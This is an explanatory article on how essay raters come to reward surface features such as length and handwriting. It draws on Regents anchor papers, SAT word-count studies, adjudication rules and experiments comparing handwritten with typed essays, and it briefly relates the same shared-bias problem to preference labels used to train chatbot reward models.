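# Rater training, anchor papers and rubric design against surface-feature bias in essay scoring

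## How essays are scored and where surface features enter

Essay scoring means assigning a number to a piece of writing, usually so that a school or university can compare its writer with others. Kelly-Riley, Macklin and Whithaus (2024), in *Introduction to Volume 1, Technical and Political Contexts*, repeat the usual account of its American origins, which begins in 1874 with a writing sample in Harvard's entrance examination. Multiple-choice tests became more common in the 1940s because they were quicker to mark on a large scale. According to *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* (2004), a primer from the educators' association ASCD, essays began returning to large testing programs in the 1970s, along with a fast way for trained readers to score them.

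Testing programs call these readers raters. Disagreement among raters has worried testers since the 1960s, but their agreement can also be a problem, because they tend to give credit for surface features even where the scoring rules don't ask for it. Surface features are properties of a text that a reader can see without judging its content, such as length, handwriting, typeface or spelling. Whether crediting them is a fault depends on the construct, the ability or quality that a score should measure. Spelling, for example, is the construct in a spelling test but usually lies outside it in a history essay. Testers call score differences that come from something other than the construct construct-irrelevant variance. Over the decades they have tried to reduce it with rater training, sample papers, more detailed scoring rules, second readers, statistical models and length limits. Companies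 that pay people to compare chatbot answers now face a similar problem.

### From rubric to reported score

New York's Regents Examination in English is a convenient example because the state publishes much of its scoring material. In June 2026, students read a passage by Kevin Brockmeier about a city where all noise keeps stopping, and explained how one of his writing strategies develops a central idea. This section follows one handwritten response to that task.

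An essay's score starts with a rubric, the written description of what each score means. The New York State Education Department's *New York State Regents Examination in English Language Arts Part 3 Rubric* (2026) describes four levels on each of four criteria: analysis, use of evidence, organization and style, and control of conventions such as grammar and spelling. Words like "thorough" and "sufficient" separate the levels, but they mean little until a rater has seen examples. The department therefore supplies anchor papers, which are real responses chosen to illustrate a given score. The June 2026 guide has ten for this task, each with a commentary.

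Under the New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026), training on the task takes about an hour and a half. The raters are teachers, who may not score their own students. They plan their own response to the task, go through the rubric and anchors with a trainer, then score five practice papers alone and discuss the results until they feel comfortable enough to start scoring. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education has a more formal process, in which scorers work through a training pack and then a separate qualifying pack.

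Two New York teachers read the response independently, at a suggested pace of two minutes each. If they agree, the student gets that score. If they give 3 and 4, the student gets 3.5. If they are two or more points apart, a third teacher reads the response, which is called adjudication. Programs differ in how they use the third score. In New York, the student receives the score that two of the three raters share, or the middle score if all three differ. The procedure that ASCD described in 2004 averaged the third score with the closer of the first two.

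The school then doubles the resolved score. It adds four times the score of a longer argument essay and up to 24 points from multiple-choice questions, for a maximum of 56. A conversion chart turns this total into the reported score between 0 and 100, and the passing score is normally 65. The argument essay can supply 24 of the 56 points, and half a point on it is worth two raw points.

Larger programs also check raters during scoring by slipping seeded papers, which experts have already scored, unmarked into each rater's pile. Testing programs often call such a paper a "validity response", and ASCD calls them "monitor papers". Sometimes one of the two raters is a computer. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) pairs one automated score with one human score for every grade 10 essay.

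### What the anchor papers do with handwriting and length

Two minutes is little time to judge an analysis of imagery, and handwriting and length are visible before the reading starts. The June 2026 commentaries suggest that New York's test makers are aware of this. One anchor at the top level has erratic capital letters and misspellings such as "withought". The New York State Education Department notes that the handwriting may briefly slow a reader but does not interfere with a score of 4. ETS, the American organization that makes the GRE and TOEFL tests, also recommends including atypical responses among the examples in its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021).

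Another anchor, at level 2, takes about half its text straight from the passage. Raters are instructed to ignore the quotations when they judge style and conventions, so the student gets no credit for copied language. But length still plays some part in scoring. A third student, who probably ran out of time, stated an appropriate central idea and then wrote almost nothing else. That response received a 1, and according to the commentary, its style and conventions can't be assessed reliably because it contains too little original writing.

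Spelling is even less clear-cut. It is part of the construct here, as one item under one of four criteria, so a rater who marks a response down somewhat for bad spelling is following the rubric. The mistake is to let spelling also lower the credit for analysis. Some students with disabilities are officially exempt from the spelling requirement, so for them spelling is outside the construct.

### One score or several

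In holistic scoring, the rater gives the whole text one overall score. New York's raters, for example, consider four criteria but record a single score. In analytic scoring, the rater scores each listed quality separately. ACT, which runs an American college admission test, has two readers score each paper essay from 1 to 6 in each of four areas.

A student's short letter to a local newspaper, reprinted in Li and Ng's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), shows the difference. The student argues that computers benefit people because they help with schoolwork, entertain, and let people talk to those far away. The spelling is poor throughout ("benifet", "resson", "reseach"). The letter gets a 3 on a six-point holistic rubric. It takes a position with little support, the ideas within each section are poorly connected, the phrase "so as you can see" appears three times, and it isn't clear what the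 student wants the newspaper to do.

If a rater scored the same letter analytically on the same scale, plausible scores would be 3 for development, 3 for organization, 3 for awareness of audience and 1 for spelling and grammar. The level descriptions in the holistic rubric never mention spelling, so the holistic score of 3 looks right. But if an irritated rater had given it a 2, nobody could tell from that score whether weak support or weak spelling was the reason. Analytic scoring gives spelling and grammar a separate score, which a program can weight or ignore.

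Analytic scoring only works if raters can judge each quality separately. They may not, because of the halo effect, in which a rater's judgment of one quality influences the scores for others. Analytic scoring also tends to produce less agreement. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, examined 140 essays that 80 trained raters had each scored holistically and then on ten separate aspects. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.30 for the holistic scores and between 0.17 and 0.28 for the ten aspects. Keeping only the 12 raters whose scoring was statistically consistent raised the holistic figure to 0.58. These values are low for trained raters. Still, agreement is the wrong statistic for finding surface-feature bias, because if all 80 raters favored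 long essays to the same degree, alpha would, if anything, go up.

### Two readings of length

Length is the hardest surface feature to classify, because it might be evidence of the writing ability the test is meant to measure. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) name two positions. Under the "appropriate heuristic" assumption, a writer needs a certain number of words to develop an argument, and producing them in 30 minutes takes fluency, especially in a foreign language. A rater who expects a long essay to be good is therefore usually right. Under the "judgment bias" assumption, length is wholly or partly irrelevant to writing ability, and raters give long essays credit that the construct does not justify.

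Both sides accept that longer essays tend to get higher scores. Most studies in one review that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, and the pattern held for the essay in the SAT, the American college admission test. The case for rewarding length is stronger for an argumentative essay, which needs room, than for an email, which may simply ramble if it is long. The two positions are compatible, since length could be partly good evidence of quality and partly a source of undeserved credit, so it is more useful to ask how much of each there is.

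### An equation for the bias

A simple equation keeps the parts separate:

score = q + (B + b)s + c + e

Here q is the quality of the essay as the construct defines it, including any real gain in argument from the extra words. The surface feature is s. The shared bias, B, is the reward (or penalty, if negative) that all raters apply to the feature, and b is one rater's departure from B. That rater's general leniency is c, which is negative for a severe rater, one who generally gives lower scores than other raters. Chance error is e.

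In this example, two essays are of equal quality (q = 3), but one has 200 words and the other has 400. s is the number of words above 200, in hundreds, so it is 0 for the short essay and 2 for the long one. B is 0.4 points per hundred words. Rater 1 likes length a bit more than most raters do (b = 0.1) and is lenient (c = 0.2). Rater 2 likes it a bit less (b = −0.1) and is severe (c = −0.2). There is no chance error.

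| Essay | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (s = 0) | 3 + 0 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 3 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Long (s = 2) | 3 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.4 | 3.8 |

Averaging cancels both raters' quirks, but the long essay is still 0.8 points ahead, which is B times 2. The quirks of two real raters won't cancel so neatly, but those of a large enough group would, and the 0.8 would remain. Adjudication wouldn't detect it either. Rounded to whole points, the raters' scores are 3 and 3 for the short essay and 4 and 3 for the long one, and neither pair requires a third reader under New York's rules. If these were Regents argument essays, the long one would be two raw points ahead.

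This example stipulates B, but B can't be determined from ordinary scores alone. Suppose that, averaged over many raters, each extra hundred words goes with 0.6 more points. If longer essays really are better by 0.6 points per hundred words, B is zero. If they are better by only 0.2, B is 0.4. Both cases produce the same trend, and adding essays or raters would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. Whenever s and q are correlated, the trend is the sum of B and the difference in quality that goes with s.

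An experiment can separate surface features from quality by changing s while holding q constant. This is easy for handwriting, because researchers can give raters identical texts, some handwritten and some printed. The difference in scores is the presentation effect, since the quality of the text is the same. The effect of length is harder to isolate because adding 200 words to an essay always adds some content, good or bad.

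The other way is to measure quality independently of the essay scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues tried this with 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, which trained ETS raters had scored. They combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into a proficiency measure, which they used as a stand-in for quality. This measure correlated only moderately with length (0.36). Adding length to a model that already contained proficiency explained another 24 percent of the variance in scores. Raters may have favored longer essays, but the proficiency measure included no independent test of writing. Some of the 24 percent could therefore be real writing quality that grades and listening tests miss, as the researchers acknowledge.

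Fleckenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easily B can get into the expert scores used as a yardstick. They chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores, and gave them to 84 trainee teachers, who on average scored the longer ones lower. The trainees may have been biased against length. But if the experts had rewarded length, a long essay would be worse than a short one with the same expert score, and a trainee with no length bias would correctly score it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider it implausible that novices are less biased than trained raters. They may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

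### Which part each remedy aims at

Training raters to disregard a feature is meant to reduce B, as well as b for raters who are more influenced by the feature than the rest. Anchor papers, qualifying tests and seeded papers pull individual raters toward a reference score, which mostly reduces b and c. They can reduce B only if the experts who set the reference scores were free of it. Analytic rubrics are meant to reduce B by giving a feature such as spelling its own score, so that it doesn't affect the others. Double scoring and adjudication reduce b, c and e. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates writer ability, task or criterion difficulty and rater severity on one scale, corrects mainly for c. Length limits don't change B, but they reduce the differences in s, so the bias has less effect on scores.

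The same terms apply when people compare chatbot answers. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which of two or more answers a person judged better. The judges usually follow annotation guidelines, written instructions that serve roughly as a rubric. Developers then train a reward model on the labels to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions to train the chatbot. Choosing between two answers removes c, since a lenient judge is lenient toward both, but it doesn't remove B. If most people favor longer answers for their length alone, the labels will contain that bias and the reward model will learn it. Collecting more labels from the same sort of people only makes the model learn the bias more accurately.

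## Double scoring and essay length on the SAT

The SAT included an essay from March 2005 until 2021, and two people scored each student's essay. Within weeks, people complained that these readers rewarded length. The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT, responded by counting the words in 2,820 essays.

Students had 25 minutes to argue for a point of view on a broad question, such as whether success requires failure. Two trained readers each gave the essay a holistic score from 1 to 6, or a 0 if it was blank, off topic or impossible to read. The total was the sum of the two scores, normally from 2 to 12. If the readers differed by more than one point, an expert also scored the essay, and the total became double the expert's score. The essay counted for about a quarter of the writing section, and multiple-choice questions for the rest.

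### Perelman's 90 percent

Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked at scored sample essays soon after the first sitting. In *New SAT*, a Los Angeles Times article, he wrote that he could guess an essay's score from its length "even from across a room". The New York Times printed a stronger version of this claim, repeated in CJR's *Obfuscate Your Way to The Top* (2005), that anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be right over 90 percent of the time. The shortest samples, at about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, at about 400, scored 6.

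The 90 percent figure comes from a small sample, though. PrepScholar's *How Does ACT Essay Length Affect Your Score?* puts it at 54 essays, including the set that the program used to train its readers. Programs choose training papers to illustrate each score clearly, so the set probably had far more 1s and 6s than an ordinary batch of essays. Most real essays fall in the middle of the scale, where length is a worse guide to the score. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the live test. It is more worrying as a description of the training, because readers could learn to reward length if nearly all the sample 6s they see are long.

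Perelman's second complaint was that the scorers' guide told readers to tolerate factual errors that didn't affect the quality of the essay. One sample essay with a perfect score misdated the attack on Fort Sumter that opened the American Civil War. This makes his first complaint worse, because filling the page is much easier if an invented example can earn as much credit as a true one.

Five years later Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old in New York, asked fellow students how many lines they had written and what score they got. According to UPI (2010), longer essays almost always scored higher among the 115 collected, and Beckman put the odds of a correlation that strong arising by chance at 10 to the minus 18. The College Board agreed that longer essays scored higher, so whether the correlation was due to chance was not in dispute.

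### The College Board's word count

For *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007), Kobrin, Deng and Shaw sampled essays from the first three sittings, written to six prompts, to represent the main racial and language groups among test-takers. Temporary staff counted each essay's words and paragraphs and recorded whether it reached the second page and whether it used the first person.

The average essay had 290 words and a total score of 7.1. The correlation between word count and score was .62 overall, and between .57 and .68 for individual prompts. Word count alone explained 39 percent of the variance in scores. Based on the published standard deviations, an extra hundred words was associated with about 1.3 more points on the total score, or 0.65 points per reader.

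That relationship is strong, but much weaker than Perelman's. Predictions from word count had a standard error of 1.36 points on the total. If the errors were roughly normal, someone guessing from word count would have come within half a point of the two readers' average a little over half the time. Clear exceptions included a 220-word essay that got an 11 and a 329-word essay that got a perfect 12.

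Critics also suspected that readers liked the five-paragraph essay that many American schools teach. Students who wrote five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7, against 5.6 for those who wrote one. But longer essays tend to have more paragraphs, and adding the number of paragraphs to a model that already had the other three features explained only another 0.1 percent of the variance in scores.

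Some students believed that reaching the second page would help by making the essay look long. The 84 percent of essays that reached it averaged 7.4, and the rest averaged 5.3. Most of this gap reflects word count, but after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for it, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. If two essays have the same number of words and only one reaches the second page, the difference is mostly due to large handwriting or wide spacing, neither of which develops an argument.

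The remaining 0.7 points therefore look like a reward for appearance, though there are other explanations. The staff made mistakes in counting words. When a second person recounted about a tenth of the essays, 6 percent of the counts differed by more than 50 words, so reaching the second page may partly reflect real length that the counts missed. The adjustment also assumes that each extra word is worth the same at every length, which may not hold for the very short essays that stop on page one. Reaching the second page explained only about 1.5 percent of the variance beyond word count, so even if all of that was bias, it would account for little of the relationship between length and score.

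Kobrin and colleagues defended the scoring by arguing that developing a point of view takes a certain length, a version of the "appropriate heuristic" argument. This is convincing for very short essays, because a hundred words barely has room for a position and one example. It's less convincing for the difference between 350 and 450 words, and a single correlation doesn't separate the two cases.

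They acknowledged that their study was not an experiment and described one that would be useful. Researchers would write essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and readers would score them in the usual way. The added text would be mostly padding, so if the longer essays scored higher, better development is unlikely to be the reason.

Time pressure may also matter. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, a later book chapter by Perelman, combines College Board reports, Beckman's numbers and data from MIT. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman concludes that the short test creates the link between length and score. But the comparison mixes different students,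 tasks and readers. MIT students probably vary less in writing ability than SAT-takers do, which by itself would weaken the correlation. Even if time is the cause, the pattern could reflect either bias toward length or real differences in writing fluency, which also matters more when time is short.

### Why a second reader doesn't help with length

The score equation shows what double scoring can do about any of this. With subscripts for the two readers, their average is

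average = q + Bs + ½(b₁ + b₂)s + ½(c₁ + c₂) + ½(e₁ + e₂)

If the two readers' quirks, leniency and chance errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the variance these cause and shrinks the typical error by about 29 percent. Students benefit because their scores depend less on one reader's mood. But averaging does not reduce Bs, the reward for length that both readers share.

Adjudication depends on the difference between the two scores:

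difference = (b₁ − b₂)s + (c₁ − c₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

B has dropped out completely, so even the strictest adjudication rule can't detect it.

Suppose a 400-word essay deserves a 4, but both readers give it a 5 because of its length. Since they agree, no expert sees the essay, and the student gets a 10 instead of an 8. That two-point error is larger than the standard deviation of SAT essay scores, which was 1.7.

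Adjudication can even make the final score less accurate. Suppose the second reader ignores length but is a little harsh and gives the long essay a 3. Added to the first reader's 5, that makes 8, which is correct, though partly by luck. But the two scores are two points apart, so the essay goes to an expert. If the expert also gives extra credit for length and scores it a 5, the student gets a 10.

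High agreement between readers isn't reassuring either, because readers who only estimated length would also look very reliable. Perelman's chapter quotes Attali and Burstein, who worked on automated scoring, as saying that a program that considers only essay length could agree with human readers almost as well as they agree with one another.

Programs can also push their readers toward this kind of agreement. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, points out that raters who disagree with their partners too often face retraining or dismissal, so they learn to conform to an imaginary consensus. They lose their independence, and two raters who always agreed would amount to one. Linacre's argument isn't about length, but it applies here. If most readers reward length, one who doesn't will disagree with partners more often and may be sent for retraining.

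### Does it matter how a program settles disagreements?

Programs use several rules for combining a third reading with the first two. Suppose the first two readers give an essay 2 and 5, and a third gives it 4. The rules produce these totals on the SAT's scale:

| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Add the first two scores and skip the third reading | 7 |
| Average all three scores and double the result ("parity") | 7.3 |
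| Double the third score and drop the others, as the SAT did | 8 |
| Double the middle score, similar to New York's rule when all three differ | 8 |
| Add the third score and the closer of the first two ("tertium quid") | 9 |

The same three scores can produce a total anywhere from 7 to 9, depending on the rule, so the choice of rule matters to the student. But it has no effect on a bias that all three readers share. If essay length added one point to each reader's score, every total in the table would be two points too high.

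Most research on these rules examines their effect on reliability. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four rules that were common among American testing agencies. Some were associated with higher reliability than others, but in some cases the improvement may have been artificial. If a program drops the 2 in the example above and keeps the 5 and the 4, its records show two readers who nearly agree, even if 2 was the best score. Johnson and colleagues also found that the choice of rule can change the percentage of papers that pass.

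Elosua Oliden (2022) compared the simple average, parity and tertium quid on a writing task from a professional setting. Tertium quid was more reliable, but its scores fitted less well with the assumption that they all measured a single ability.

A Pennsylvania study, Hill's *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (2001), comes closer to measuring whether adjudication is worth the effort. It used data from more than 1,500 students who each wrote four essays. Two independent teams of three scored every essay from 1 to 4 on each of five qualities. Because every essay already had a third reading, Hill could test whether different rules brought the teams' results closer together.

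The strictest rule required a third reading whenever the first two scorers disagreed on any of the five qualities. This meant rereading 79 percent of the essays, but it barely improved agreement between the teams. The correlation between their totals was .85 with or without adjudication, and the average gap fell only from 2.6 points to 2.5. The share of essays on which the teams came within two points of each other rose from 56 to 68 percent, but most of that increase came from adjudication making nearly all the totals even numbers. When Hill rounded the unadjudicated totals up to even numbers, the share was 64 percent.

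Rereading only the borderline essays took less work, but it didn't help much either. When an essay needed passes from both scorers, 18 percent passed with one team and failed with the other. Sending split decisions to a third scorer reduced this to 13 percent but required rereading 18 percent of the essays. Passing every essay that either scorer had passed gave 14 percent with no rereading.

Judging students on three essays instead of one helped far more than adjudication did. With three essays, the teams disagreed about 9 percent of students without any adjudication, and the best adjudication rule only brought this down to 8 percent. A program that can afford more scoring should probably pay for a second essay before a third reader. A second essay still wouldn't remove a bias toward length that readers share, since a student who writes a lot on one essay is likely to do so on the next. Hill's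 two teams could also have agreed partly because both liked long essays, and the .85 can't rule that out.

Other work suggests that adjudication can miss even ordinary errors. *When raters disagree, then what* covers a 1997 scoring session of the Test of Spoken English, where the rule for when to get a third rating could miss unusual ratings that a statistical check of the whole rating pattern would flag for review. Programs that save money by giving only some responses a second reading can also treat students unfairly. *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from the scoring company Measurement Inc., gives the example of a student whose response gets a 0 and a 1, and then a 1 from a supervisor. A student with an equally good response but only one reader might be left with the 0.

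### Three scores, then no national essay

The College Board replaced the essay in March 2016. *Validity of SAT® Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) describes the new version as optional and 50 minutes long. Students read a passage of 650 to 750 words and explained how its author builds an argument. Two readers each gave separate scores from 1 to 4 for reading, analysis and writing, and the program added the two readers' scores in each category to get three scores from 2 to 8.

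Adjudication worked much as before. College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) specifies that when two scores for the same quality differ by more than one point, a senior third reader scores it, and that score is doubled to replace the pair. The third reader didn't see the earlier scores or know that the essay was being rescored. The rule became looser in practice, because one point is a third of the range on the 1-to-4 scale but only a fifth on the earlier 1-to-6 scale.

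Length may have mattered less on the new essay, because students had twice as long to write and a passage to write about. But there seems to be no published word count for it like the one from 2005, so nobody outside the College Board can say whether the correlation between length and score fell. Marini and colleagues found that, among 183,460 students, the new essay scores improved predictions of first-year college grades even after accounting for scores on the SAT's reading and writing section. A score that gave undeserved credit for length could still predict grades well, though, because fluent or diligent students may both write longer essays and get better grades.

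In January 2021 the College Board announced the end of the optional essay. It said the pandemic had sped up existing plans to reduce the demands on students, according to WVTF's *SAT Discontinues Subject Tests And Optional Essay* (2021). The Washington Examiner's *College Board to drop SAT essay and subject tests* quotes an exception for states that require the essay when students take the SAT at school. The College Board still prints an essay rubric in its teachers' guide to the digital SAT.

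## Training raters to treat handwritten and typed essays alike

A second reader can't remove a bias that both readers share, but training that explains the bias to raters might. Handwriting is a good test case because the presentation effect is a direct measure of the bias.

The oldest experiments compared good handwriting with bad. In 1927 a researcher named James asked teachers to score four average compositions by high school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers scored them again with the handwriting reversed. The legible versions scored 9 points higher, as Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) recount in *It Is More Than Just the Message*. They also pooled nine later comparisons and found that the less legible version of a text scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on average, which would move an essay from the middle of the group to about the 22nd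 percentile. The penalty was larger for school students' texts (1.03) than for college students' (0.39).

But none of the nine comparisons used trained scorers, so they are a better guide to ordinary grading than to a testing program. According to Tes, a British magazine for teachers, a 2005 review by Michelle Meadows and Lucy Billington found handwriting bias in many studies, but not in some newer studies of formal exam marking. Handwriting also affects some graders more than others. In a 1972 experiment that Graham and colleagues cite, graders with neat handwriting gave neat essays more credit, while graders with messy handwriting didn't.

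### The surprise at ETS

Raters may score neat handwriting above messy handwriting, but ETS researchers found that handwritten essays had an advantage over typed ones. They had expected the reverse when they studied the question in the early 1990s, as ETS prepared to offer its Praxis tests for beginning teachers both on paper and on computer. Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) reported the result in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?*, and the same four researchers published it in a journal as Powers, Fowles and colleagues (1994).

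In *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues (1993) describe a study in which 32 people each wrote one essay by hand and another on a word processor. The researchers copied all 64 essays into the other form, and readers scored the originals and copies mixed together on a six-point holistic scale. Handwritten versions got higher average scores whether the essay was first written by hand or on a computer. Copying in both directions was a good precaution, because researchers who only type up handwritten essays can't tell whether lower scores come from readers' dislike of print or from damage done in the copying. The handwritten copies left out obvious typing errors, which could explain part of the gap for essays that began on a computer, but not for those that began on paper.

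The ETS researchers suspected that readers expected more polish from print, felt closer to the writer of a handwritten page and gave hard-to-read passages the benefit of the doubt. Typed essays also looked shorter. So the researchers repeated the experiment with new readers and different training. Trainers explained that handwritten and typed essays make different impressions, told readers to apply the same criteria to both, used practice papers in both forms and checked whether readers' standards differed. The researchers also double-spaced the typed essays to make them look longer.

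The gap shrank by about 25 percent. The remaining gap was small by most standards, and the researchers predicted it would have very little effect on who became certified to teach. They still recommended the new training and continued monitoring during live scoring. Because they had changed both the training and the spacing, they couldn't tell which had helped. In a later ETS study, *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) again found a slight advantage for handwriting. Reading the essays on a screen instead of on paper made no difference.

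Wolfe and colleagues at ACT got a different result with essays by 157 tenth-graders. Average scores for handwritten essays fell from 3.50 to 3.27 when the essays were typed, but scores for typed essays also fell, from 4.10 to 3.83, when they were copied out by hand. Raters seemed to be penalizing copies in general. The copyists had added about two errors to each essay the researchers examined, and the copies looked shorter than the originals. Studies that measure the presentation effect therefore need to check the copying carefully.

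### Three grades and three formats

The question became more pressing as schools bought computers. Experiments by Michael Russell of Boston College and his colleagues found that students who were used to computers did much better on essay tests when they could type. The Canadian province of Alberta already let students choose between typing and handwriting, and the share who typed rose from 6.7 percent in 1996 to 24.5 percent in 2000. If raters gave typed essays lower scores, students used to computers would lose some of the benefit of typing.

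In *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) took 172 handwritten essays on topics from the Massachusetts state test and typed them with all errors intact. A check of 3,524 typed words found only three copying mistakes, far too few to explain a large difference in scores. Raters, nearly all of them teachers of the same grade, saw the essays handwritten, single-spaced in 12-point type or double-spaced in 14-point type. No rater saw the same essay twice.

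Each rater gave 1 to 6 points for topic development and 1 to 4 for English conventions. Adding two raters' scores gave a total between 4 and 20.

| Grade | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Handwritten essays scored higher than typed ones in every grade, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Double-spacing the typed essays made little difference in grades 4 and 8. In grade 10, the double-spaced essays scored lowest, though the difference from single-spaced essays could be due to chance. Russell and Tao suggest that rater training, not double-spacing, had narrowed the gap at ETS.

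### Why print might cost points

When Russell and Tao interviewed the raters afterwards, none initially thought they had applied different standards. The raters offered explanations only after hearing about the presentation effect. Such explanations are weak evidence, but Russell and Tao tested one of them separately.

Most raters said they had noticed more mechanical errors in print. Two other readers then marked errors in 30 eighth-grade essays, each reading half in handwriting and half in print. They found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in print and 4.7 in handwriting. They also found about four times as many confusing passages in print. The words were the same in both versions, so the readers must have missed many of the errors in handwriting.

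Raters see more of the errors in typed essays, which makes it less obvious which score is biased. Conventions are part of what this test measures, so the typed essay's conventions score may be the more accurate one. That reasoning doesn't apply to the topic development score, because its rubric doesn't mention spelling or punctuation. In grade 8, that score fell from 9.2 for handwriting to 7.9 for single-spaced type.

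Raters also expected more of typed essays. Their own students usually drafted by hand and typed the final version, so an error in a typed essay looked like careless proofreading, while the same error in a handwritten essay looked like one the student would have fixed with more time. Five raters had to keep reminding themselves that the typed essays weren't final drafts.

The third explanation is that handwriting gives raters a sense of the writer as a person. Four raters felt a stronger connection to students whose handwriting they could see, and one took crossings-out as a sign that students "really tried hard". Wolfe and colleagues had found something similar when they asked four raters to think aloud while scoring three essays each. The raters commented on the writer's voice about twice per handwritten essay and 1.2 times per typed one. But different students had written the two sets,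 and the typed essays in the wider study were longer and better, so handwriting may not have caused the difference.

### The script font and the extra training

For *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) recruited 12 new raters and used another 60 eighth-grade essays. All 12 had the same three hours of standard training, using only handwritten anchor papers. Eight of them, who didn't know about the presentation effect, then scored the essays in four formats. Again, no rater saw the same essay twice.

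| Format | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 15.30 |
| Typed | 14.02 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 14.83 |
| Typed in a script font | 15.75 |

Typing lowered the essays' scores by 1.3 points. Correcting the spelling in the typed essays raised their scores by 0.8 points, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. The corrections also made the essays better by the rubric's standards, so some of the increase was deserved.

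The script font, which resembled cursive handwriting, removed the gap completely and would have cost very little to use. Russell and Tao rejected it because four of the eight raters complained that it was hard to read and tired their eyes. One wrote on the score sheet that the best they could do was "scan for predictable features". Two others had trouble reading carefully and tended to score on a general impression. The font may have closed the gap partly by making raters read less carefully, which the average scores alone could not show.

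The other four raters received extra training about the presentation effect. It had five parts:

1. They reviewed past research on the effect.
2. They compared handwritten and typed versions of the same responses, looking at how long each seemed and how visible its errors were.
3. They scored four responses in both forms and discussed how appearance had influenced their scores.
4. The trainers suggested keeping a mental count of mechanical errors while reading carefully.
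5. The trainers encouraged them to think about what was influencing their judgment before settling on a score.

These raters then scored handwritten and ordinary typed versions of the 60 essays. The handwritten versions averaged 15.07 and the typed versions 15.22. The 1.28-point advantage for handwriting had become a 0.15-point advantage for type, small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the change came from the typed essays, which scored 1.2 points higher than with untrained raters. Handwritten essays scored only 0.2 points lower. If the mental count had made raters better at spotting errors in handwriting, the handwritten scores should have fallen further. The raters seem mainly to have become more lenient toward typed essays. Russell and Tao see a practical benefit in this, because a program that introduces typing could still compare its scores with those from earlier years, when essays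 were handwritten.

### How much four raters can show

Only four raters received the extra training, and nobody measured how they scored typed essays beforehand. They may already have been less affected by print than the other eight. The statistical tests treat the 60 essays as the sample, so they are a poor guide to how other raters would respond. The training had a statistically significant effect on the gap in total scores and in conventions, but not on the gap in topic development, where the case for calling the gap bias is strongest.

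The four raters had also just learned that raters tend to give typed essays lower scores, so they could have compensated by adding points to some typed essays without reading any differently. Russell and Tao didn't test them again weeks later, when the warning might have worn off, so the ETS advice to keep monitoring the effect during live scoring seems sensible.

Agreement between raters didn't clearly improve. The trained pairs gave identical totals to 27 percent of handwritten essays and 30 percent of typed ones, compared with 47 and 33 percent for the untrained pairs. But the trained pairs came within one point of each other more often, on 84 and 81 percent of essays compared with 77 and 71 percent. Removing a bias that raters share needn't affect how often they agree, so judging the training only by agreement could make it look like a failure even if it reduced the bias.

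Equal averages don't show that raters judged each essay correctly either. Suppose typing lowers the score of an essay full of misspellings by two points and doesn't affect the score of a clean one. If trained raters simply add one point to every typed essay, an equal mix of the two kinds will have the same average in both forms, but the misspelled essays will still be scored a point too low and the clean ones a point too high. Comparing each essay's handwritten and typed scores would help reveal this. Even so, matching the handwritten scores is the right goal only if they were accurate, which is doubtful when handwriting hides errors.

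Russell and Tao called their evidence preliminary and asked for a replication with more raters and essays. Graham and colleagues later wrote that the ETS study had found something similar, but training in that study removed only a quarter of the gap, whereas Russell and Tao's removed all of it. Two decades after Russell and Tao's experiment, Lestari (2024) reviewed 47 studies for *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* and found very little research on whether training reduces this bias.

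### Which form do raters favor now?

One study in Lestari's review used essays from IELTS, an English test for non-native speakers. Handwritten essays again scored higher than typed versions, and the difference was largest when the handwriting was hard to read. Poor handwriting therefore raised scores, the opposite of what James found in 1927. A likely reason is that it hides errors, which matter a great deal in a language test. *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in L2 writing assessment*, a study of an English placement test at the University of Illinois, found no effect of legibility, but its four raters still scored typed copies lower than handwritten ones.

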